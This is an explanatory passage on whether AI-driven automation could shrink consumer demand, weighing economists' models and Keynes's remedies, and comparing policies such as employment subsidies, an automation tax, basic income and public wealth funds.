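Citadel Securities argues that computing costs will slow automation, because rapid adoption would raise the price of computing capacity until some workers were cheaper than AI. A shortage of chips or electricity could delay job losses in this way, but not for long if the cost of AI kept falling by 30 per cent a year, the rate Chen assumes.

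### Who receives the income and what they spend

Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, asks where the money would go if the labour share fell from 56 to 46 per cent. Most of it would go to the owners of firms, computing equipment and other capital. Chen's figures give a rough estimate of the effect on consumption. If households consume 85 cents of an extra dollar of wages and 35 cents of an extra dollar of capital income, moving 10 per cent of national income from wages to capital would reduce consumption by 5 per cent of national income. With Chen's lower figure of 15 cents for capital income, the fall would be 7 per cent of national income.

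Both sides can cite the large share of spending that already comes from the rich. Chen reports estimates that the top fifth of American earners account for 47 to 65 per cent of consumer spending. High earners evidently keep spending, so some of the lost demand would come back as their capital income grew. But the top fifth includes many lawyers, managers and programmers who live mainly on salaries that AI threatens. Chen calculates that a 10 per cent fall in the top fifth's income would cut total consumption by 4.7 to 6.5 per cent, assuming they cut spending in proportion. People with savings could cut less.

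In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers what would happen if owners' wants were satiated, so that they bought hardly any more however rich they became. On an imaginary island, 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts with tools supplied by ten owners. Each owner consumes ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to coconuts, and cheaper fish may even leave them better off. When machines take over the coconuts as well, the workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The owners still want only 200 items a day, although the machines could produce 10,000.

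Imas illustrates this with a numerical example. Workers receive 60 per cent of income, and 38 units of consumption do not depend on income. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents, so the average marginal propensity to consume is 0.62. With no investment, output is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62), or 100. AI then cuts the labour share to 5 per cent, which lowers the average propensity to 0.235. It also cuts prices by 30 per cent, but people already have nearly all they want, so the consumption that does not depend on income rises by only 2 units, to 40. Output falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52, a drop of nearly 48 per cent.

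The labour share does not have to fall that far for output to shrink. With the same figures, output is less than 100 once the labour share falls below about 57 per cent. But if cheaper goods raised the 38 by half, to 57, the labour share could fall to about 33 per cent before output shrank. The result depends heavily on how much more people buy when prices fall.

Past experience suggests they buy a lot more. Imas mentions air conditioning, international travel and video games, and expects AI to create new things for wealthy owners to want. Citadel Securities points to Keynes's 1930 prediction of a fifteen-hour working week, which failed because people chose to consume far more instead. That history mostly concerns people with ordinary incomes, so it is weaker evidence of how the very rich would spend another billion dollars. Imas answers the question in the essay's title with "Probably not",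 and treats weak demand as more likely to slow growth than to shrink the economy.

### Whether investment fills the gap

Money that owners do not spend on consumption can still pay for data centres, power stations and houses. In February 2026, Citadel Securities put American investment in AI at $650 billion, or 2 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). The spending had already lifted hiring in construction.

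Replacing consumption worth 5 per cent of national income would take additional investment two and a half times as large as all AI investment was then. Offsetting the three-point fall in the labour share that Fornaro and Wolf consider would take much less, about 1.5 per cent of national income on the same assumptions. A strong investment boom could cover that for a while, but the loss of wages may be permanent, and firms do not need to keep building data centres at the same pace once they have enough. Fornaro and Wolf find this pattern even when the central bank maintains full employment, with investment driving the early boom and the natural rate of interest later falling below its starting level. They add that AI which speeds up scientific discovery might raise demand instead, because the prospect of faster growth encourages people to invest and consume.

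Imas works out an extreme case in which the labour share collapses and investment starts at 15 per cent of output. To keep output at 100, investment would have to rise to more than half of output. Imas thinks this is unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. Without them, output falls to about 37.

These models assume that saving rises when income moves from workers to owners. Benzell and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in "Robots Are Us", which Imas summarises. In their model, lower wages leave people with less to save, so the economy gradually accumulates less capital and later generations become poorer. Output falls because people save too little, and more consumption would make things worse. Fornaro and Wolf rule out this effect by assuming that workers save nothing.

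### Prices and interest rates

Lower prices are the most direct way for consumers to gain from AI. According to an old argument, when people save money on one product, they spend it on another. Shearing (2026), in *On that AI “doom loop”*, applies this to the customers of insurers and travel agents. Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, applies it to food delivery and argues that if competition wipes out the delivery company's margin, the money goes to diners, delivery workers and restaurants.

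The argument that falling prices could offset falling wages is strong where competition forces firms to pass on their savings. Chen accepts that this offset is possible but sees three obstacles. Firms may keep the savings as profit. Households spend heavily on housing, health care and education, which AI may not make much cheaper. And mortgage payments stay the same when prices and wages fall. In Chen's example, a borrower whose income is one and a half times the required debt payments has about a 2 per cent chance of default in a year. A permanent 20 per cent pay cut raises that chance to 18 per cent.

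Interest rates could do more than prices to prevent a shortfall. Besides encouraging investment, a lower real rate gives capitalists less reason to save. But the zero lower bound limits how far a central bank can cut, and in Fornaro and Wolf's example the bank reaches it some years after the AI boom begins. The real policy rate starts at only about half a per cent, so even a small fall in the natural rate leaves no room for further cuts. A country that began with higher rates could offset a larger loss of consumption before reaching the limit.

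### The Citrini scenario and the national accounts

The best-known version of the argument is a fictional memo, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published in February 2026. Brady (2026) attributes it to James Van Geelen of the analysis firm Citrini Research and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. The memo is dated June 2028, when unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and American shares have fallen 38 per cent from their peak. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". According to *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (Hybrid Horizons, 2026), the memo helped cause a real fall in share prices on 23 February, when IBM shares lost about 13 per cent.

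The memo describes "Ghost GDP", which appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". Albrecht replied that no such thing can exist, because every dollar of output is a dollar of income to someone. Citadel Securities added that output cannot rise while total demand collapses, since GDP is also the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. Even goods that firms produce but fail to sell count as investment in inventories.

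The objection correctly rules out output rising while total spending falls, but it does not rule out output below potential. In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, output, income and spending all equal about 93. The accounts balance even though the economy could produce more, because they measure only what people produced, not what the unemployed could have produced.

The memo is also less contradictory than its critics suggest. It combines rapid growth in nominal GDP with a slump, but Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom* notes that the recession starts in the second quarter of 2027. The rapid growth seems to come mainly before that, while companies are reinvesting record profits in computing. An investment boom with weak consumption can be followed by a recession without violating any accounting rule. But the money in such a boom circulates through chipmakers and builders, so "Ghost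 GDP" describes it poorly. Chen defines the term more usefully as the growth of output minus the growth of labour income. This measures how far workers are falling behind, which can happen even at full employment.

Citadel Securities overstates the conditions for a lasting slump, which it lists as near-total replacement of labour, hardly any new investment, no fiscal response and unlimited computing capacity. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a three-percentage-point rise in the capital share lowers output by 7 per cent if the real interest rate does not fall. Shearing thinks the memo overstates the costs of AI but accepts the central mechanism: if a few technology firms earned very large profits and saved them, demand and income could fall across the economy. He expects governments to respond by taxing and spending those profits.

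## Policies against an AI demand shortfall

In Keynes's theory, a country whose spending falls short of potential output can invest more or consume more. It can also keep output the same and share the work by having everyone work less. Most current proposals for dealing with an AI slump use at least one of these remedies.

### Keynes's three remedies

In chapter 22 of the *General Theory*, Keynes imagined an economy with an output of 100, of which 90 was consumption and 10 was net investment (additions to capital beyond replacing what wears out). Full employment would raise output to 115. If people kept their existing spending habits, consumption would rise only to 100, so net investment would have to rise to 15. If people could be led to consume 103, net investment of 12 would be enough.

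Keynes wanted "to advance on both fronts at once", raising both investment and consumption. He thought the reformers who blamed slumps on under-consumption were right in practice, so long as investment depended on private guesswork. But he thought they undervalued investment, since Britain could still gain a great deal from more capital.

He called shorter hours "a premature policy". In his example, if output moves in step with hours, cutting each person's hours by about 13 per cent would give everyone a job but leave output at 100. He believed most people would prefer extra income to extra leisure, and saw no reason to force leisure on them.

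Keynes (1943), in *The Long-Term Problem of Full Employment*, proposed shorter hours for the third of three phases after the war. He predicted that in the first phase, perhaps five years long, urgent investment would exceed what people wanted to save, so the government would need rationing and investment controls. In the second, lasting another five or ten years, useful but less urgent projects could absorb the savings. By the third, the country would have so much capital that further investment would be wasteful. The government should then discourage saving and encourage consumption, shorter hours and more holidays, which he called "a wonderfully good way of getting rid of money". According to Walker (2008), in *J. Bradford DeLong calls for “more aggregate demand.” Some of the responses*, Keynes went further in a 1945 letter to the poet T. S. Eliot, describing investment as "first aid" and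 working less as the "ultimate solution".

Keynes's reasoning for shorter hours applies to a society that has most of what it wants, not to workers whose wages AI has cut. OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) recommends trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay, as The Decoder reports. But five days' pay for four days' work raises the cost of an hour's labour by 25 per cent, which gives employers a stronger reason to automate unless people get as much done in four days.

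Keynes also argued for redistribution. Inequality was often defended on the grounds that the savings of the rich pay for new capital, but in chapter 24 he argued that this is true only at full employment. Below full employment, extra saving reduces sales, which gives firms less reason to invest. Heavy death duties could therefore increase both investment and consumption if the government used the revenue to cut other taxes. He conceded that high taxes might encourage evasion and discourage risk-taking, and he thought "significant inequalities" were justified, but not ones as large as Britain's.

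This argument applies to AI if total spending is too low and AI moves income to owners who save more than workers do. It does not apply during an investment boom that already keeps everyone employed, because higher consumption would compete with investment for the same labour and materials.

### Interest rates and employment subsidies

Current proposals act at different points in the economy.

| Proposal | What it changes directly | Main difficulty |
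|---|---|---|
| Lower interest rates | The cost of borrowing and the reward for saving | Inflation early on, the zero lower bound later |
| Employment subsidies or lower labour taxes | What a worker costs a firm and takes home | Somebody else has to pay more tax |
| Tax on automation | The gain from replacing a worker | Measuring automation, and losing some of its benefits |
| Basic income | Everyone's income, whether or not they work | Cost |
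| Public wealth fund | Who owns capital and receives the profits | Acquiring the shares |
| Public spending and jobs | The government's own purchases and hiring | Acting quickly enough |

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, cutting interest rates can turn an AI slump into a boom, but this remedy has two limits.

One problem with keeping everyone employed is inflation in the early years of automation. The real wage (what a worker's pay will buy) equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker. When automation cuts the labour share from 60 to 57 per cent, output per worker has to rise by more than 5 per cent to keep the real wage from falling. In Fornaro and Wolf's example it rises by 10 per cent, but only after firms have spent years building the machines. Until then, firms will employ everyone only at a lower real wage. Money wages are slow to fall, so real wages fall through higher prices.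 If the central bank won't accept the extra inflation, it has to keep interest rates high enough to cause unemployment.

This weakens the argument that AI's productivity gains leave room for lower interest rates. In the model, inflation jumps at first and later runs slightly below target. The result depends on automation displacing workers faster than it raises productivity. A technology with large immediate productivity gains could lower inflation from the start.

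The other limit is the zero lower bound, which the central bank reaches when weak consumption follows the investment boom. Firms with disappointing sales then invest less, which also lowers potential output, so the economy loses more output than unemployment figures suggest.

Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies because they help with both problems. The government pays part of each firm's wage bill and funds this with a lump-sum tax on capitalists, which does not depend on what they earn or do. Cheaper labour holds down prices, and workers spend the extra income. In the example, a 5 per cent subsidy would bring workers' share back from 57 to 60 per cent and cost about 3 per cent of output. In the simplest version of the model, with interest rates unchanged, output would then be about 100 instead of 93, though still below potential.

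In Fornaro and Wolf's full simulation, a constant subsidy keeps inflation closer to target in the early years and reduces the loss of output after interest rates reach zero. They show the results as curves and do not state the size of the subsidy, so the simulation is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. The subsidy discourages investment while the economy is at full employment, because workers' extra spending leads the central bank to raise rates, but encourages it in a slump by improving sales.

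A cut in labour taxes works in the same way and may be easier to administer. In 1943 Keynes doubted that governments could offset sudden falls in investment by stimulating consumption, but he saw "very great attractions" in a similar idea, the economist James Meade's plan to vary social security contributions with the state of employment.

Real governments have no lump-sum tax on capitalists. A tax on profits could discourage investment, offsetting part of the benefit. Fornaro and Wolf also assume that the subsidy is too small to change which tasks firms automate. The translator from the earlier example would need a subsidy of $30 a day, or nearly 40 per cent of an $80 wage, to compete with the software. A 5 per cent subsidy would help the translator only by creating jobs elsewhere.

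### A tax on automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax that would act directly on a firm's decision to automate. In the earlier example of four firms, each layoff reduces sales by $60 a day, of which rivals lose $45, and the tax would equal that $45. Automating would then save the employer $40 a day but lose it $15 in sales and $45 in tax, leaving it $20 worse off, so it would keep the worker.

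The tax does not stop all automation. If AI became cheaper and saved $70 a day, a firm would still gain $10 after paying the tax, and the four firms together would also gain $10. In general, the tax for each automated job is

tax = lost sales × (1 − 1 ÷ number of firms).

By contrast, a universal basic income does not change the incentive to automate. Suppose it adds $10 a day to each firm's sales. A firm gets that $10 whether or not it replaces its worker, so it still gains $25 by automating. If the extra sales attract new firms, each one bears a smaller part of the loss its layoffs cause, and the incentive to automate grows.

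Payments only to displaced workers, by contrast, reduce the sales that firms lose to automation. If wage insurance replaced half of the $80 a day that a laid-off worker loses, lost sales would fall from $60 to $30. Automation that saves $40 would then benefit the firms as a group, and the tax could fall to $22.50. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the tax revenue on such payments and on retraining, so that the tax shrinks as displaced workers find better jobs.

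Their model has no central bank or interest rate. Spending from outside the sector is fixed, and the government does not borrow and spend more when sales fall. Nothing therefore replaces the lost sales unless a policy does so directly. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a central bank that maintains full employment replaces them by cutting interest rates, and the economy keeps the extra output from automation. A tax based on the original loss would then discourage useful automation.

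That difference explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. A tax that prevents automation does not reduce output in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, but in Fornaro and Wolf's it would give up the eventual 10 per cent gain. Fornaro and Wolf did not test an automation tax, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas did not test a general employment subsidy. In the four-firm example, a subsidy of $45 a day for each worker a firm keeps would discourage layoffs as much as the tax, but the government would pay money instead of collecting it. The two models are most alike at the zero lower bound, where the central bank can no longer make up for lost sales.

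One practical objection to the tax is that automation is hard to measure. A tax office would have to decide whether a firm has automated a job when it never fills a vacancy, or when three people with AI do the work of four. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll and purchasing records could give a good enough estimate. They also accept that a country acting alone could drive automation abroad, and suggest a border charge like those proposed for carbon.

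The right tax rate is also uncertain. If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, automation adds to other firms' sales and the best policy in the model is a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely because workers displaced in the past suffered large, lasting falls in earnings. They argue that even an imprecise tax would help. But losses in their model grow with the square of the error in the rate, so a tax of more than twice the correct rate could do more harm than no tax.

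### Basic income and public wealth funds

A basic income could support demand despite the finding that it does not discourage automation. If taxes on owners pay for it, it moves money from people who save a lot to people who save less. With Chen's spending estimates, each dollar transferred would raise consumption by about 50 cents (85 − 35), provided people spend the payment as they spend wages. Transfers of about 3 per cent of national income would therefore be needed to offset a fall in consumption worth 1.5 per cent of national income.

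A payment large enough to live on would cost far more. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a basic income as expensive and possibly harmful to productivity and labour supply, but adds that some form of it may become necessary if machines do nearly all the work. A smaller labour supply would then matter much less, because firms would want few workers.

In 1939 Keynes's former student George Wansbrough proposed a basic income for every family, at an estimated cost of £800 million a year. Keynes called the general idea "an important and excellent one" but considered it unthinkable in wartime, according to Sloman (2025) in *John Maynard Keynes on Universal Basic Income*. Sloman is wary of calling Keynes a supporter.

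A public wealth fund would give people income from capital without a new tax every year. OpenAI proposes a fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. It would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI leaves governments and AI companies to work out the funding. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has separately suggested an annual tax of 2.5 per cent of large companies' market value, payable in shares. OpenAI calls its ideas "early and exploratory".

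Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a more definite plan in June 2026. His bill would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a sovereign wealth fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 per cent annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. Sanders argues that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", so the public should share in the wealth it creates. The fund would also use its votes to block company decisions that harm the public.

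The dividend would be $350 billion a year, or about 1 per cent of American GDP. By the same estimates as before, it would raise consumption by about half a per cent of GDP. That would cover about a third of the consumption lost to the three-point fall in the labour share that Fornaro and Wolf consider, but only about a tenth of the consumption lost to a ten-point fall. The dividend would grow if AI companies grew as workers lost income, but if a slump began with a crash in AI shares, it would shrink just when demand needed support.

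The plan could also discourage investment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), it would cover companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, and any that later issued more shares would have to hand over half of the new shares. This would make selling shares a more expensive way to fund new data centres. However, public ownership is no longer only a left-wing idea. Axios reports that members of the Trump administration were already discussing public stakes in AI companies.

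### Public spending and jobs

A government can also add to demand by buying things and hiring people itself. In his open *Letter to Roosevelt* of 1933, Keynes argued that only public spending could provide "the initial major impulse" for a recovery, and that the government could pay for it with "borrowed or printed money". In the passage that Tax Research UK quotes, he did not expect consumers to spend enough of their existing incomes in bad times, and he expected businesses to invest more only after public spending had begun the recovery.

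By 1936 Keynes wanted "a somewhat comprehensive socialisation of investment". He meant that the state should influence the total amount of investment, and he saw no need for it to own industry. In the 1943 memorandum, he imagined public and semi-public bodies carrying out or influencing two-thirds to three-quarters of all investment under a stable long-term programme. He thought it would be easier to prevent a large fall in investment than to find projects quickly enough once the fall had begun.

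Public investment in houses, railways and flood defences has an advantage over relying on an AI investment boom. Both create work for builders, but the data centres built in an AI boom may later help firms automate office jobs. However, public investment does little for displaced office workers who cannot do construction work, and if builders are already busy, the extra spending mainly raises prices.

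Direct public employment can help people whom firms would not hire even in a boom, which is why the 1966 commission on automation recommended it. The government could pay the translator $80 a day for work that the public values but no firm would buy, such as translating for immigrants in hospitals. Unlike a basic income, this would give the translator a job as well as money to spend. But finding enough useful work is difficult. If software could do the translating equally well for $50 a day, the government would be paying the extra $30 just to provide the job.

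### Whether governments would act

Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* (2026), a column written after February's fall in share prices, argues that governments know how to fix weak demand but may not act in time. During the pandemic, Western governments provided stimulus worth over 6 per cent of GDP, and output and employment quickly recovered. The inflation that followed turned officials and voters against large deficits. Governments also lacked the political support to raise taxes, and central banks were keeping interest rates high. The column suggests that a slow, diffuse loss of jobs to AI would be less likely than a virus to change the minds of officials and voters.

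A lack of fiscal room is less of a problem for policies that tax the owners of capital than for those that rely on borrowing. Fornaro and Wolf's employment subsidy need not widen the deficit, but it requires a legislature willing to impose the tax. Cutting labour taxes without replacing the revenue would be harder to sustain, because governments in most advanced economies depend heavily on these taxes and would already be losing revenue as wages fell.

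Rules legislated in advance would act faster than a new law and reduce the need for quick agreement in a crisis. Under a scheme like Meade's, contributions would fall whenever unemployment rose. OpenAI's paper also includes fast-response safety-net programmes, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). But a rule based on unemployment alone could add to inflation if the people out of work lacked the skills employers wanted.
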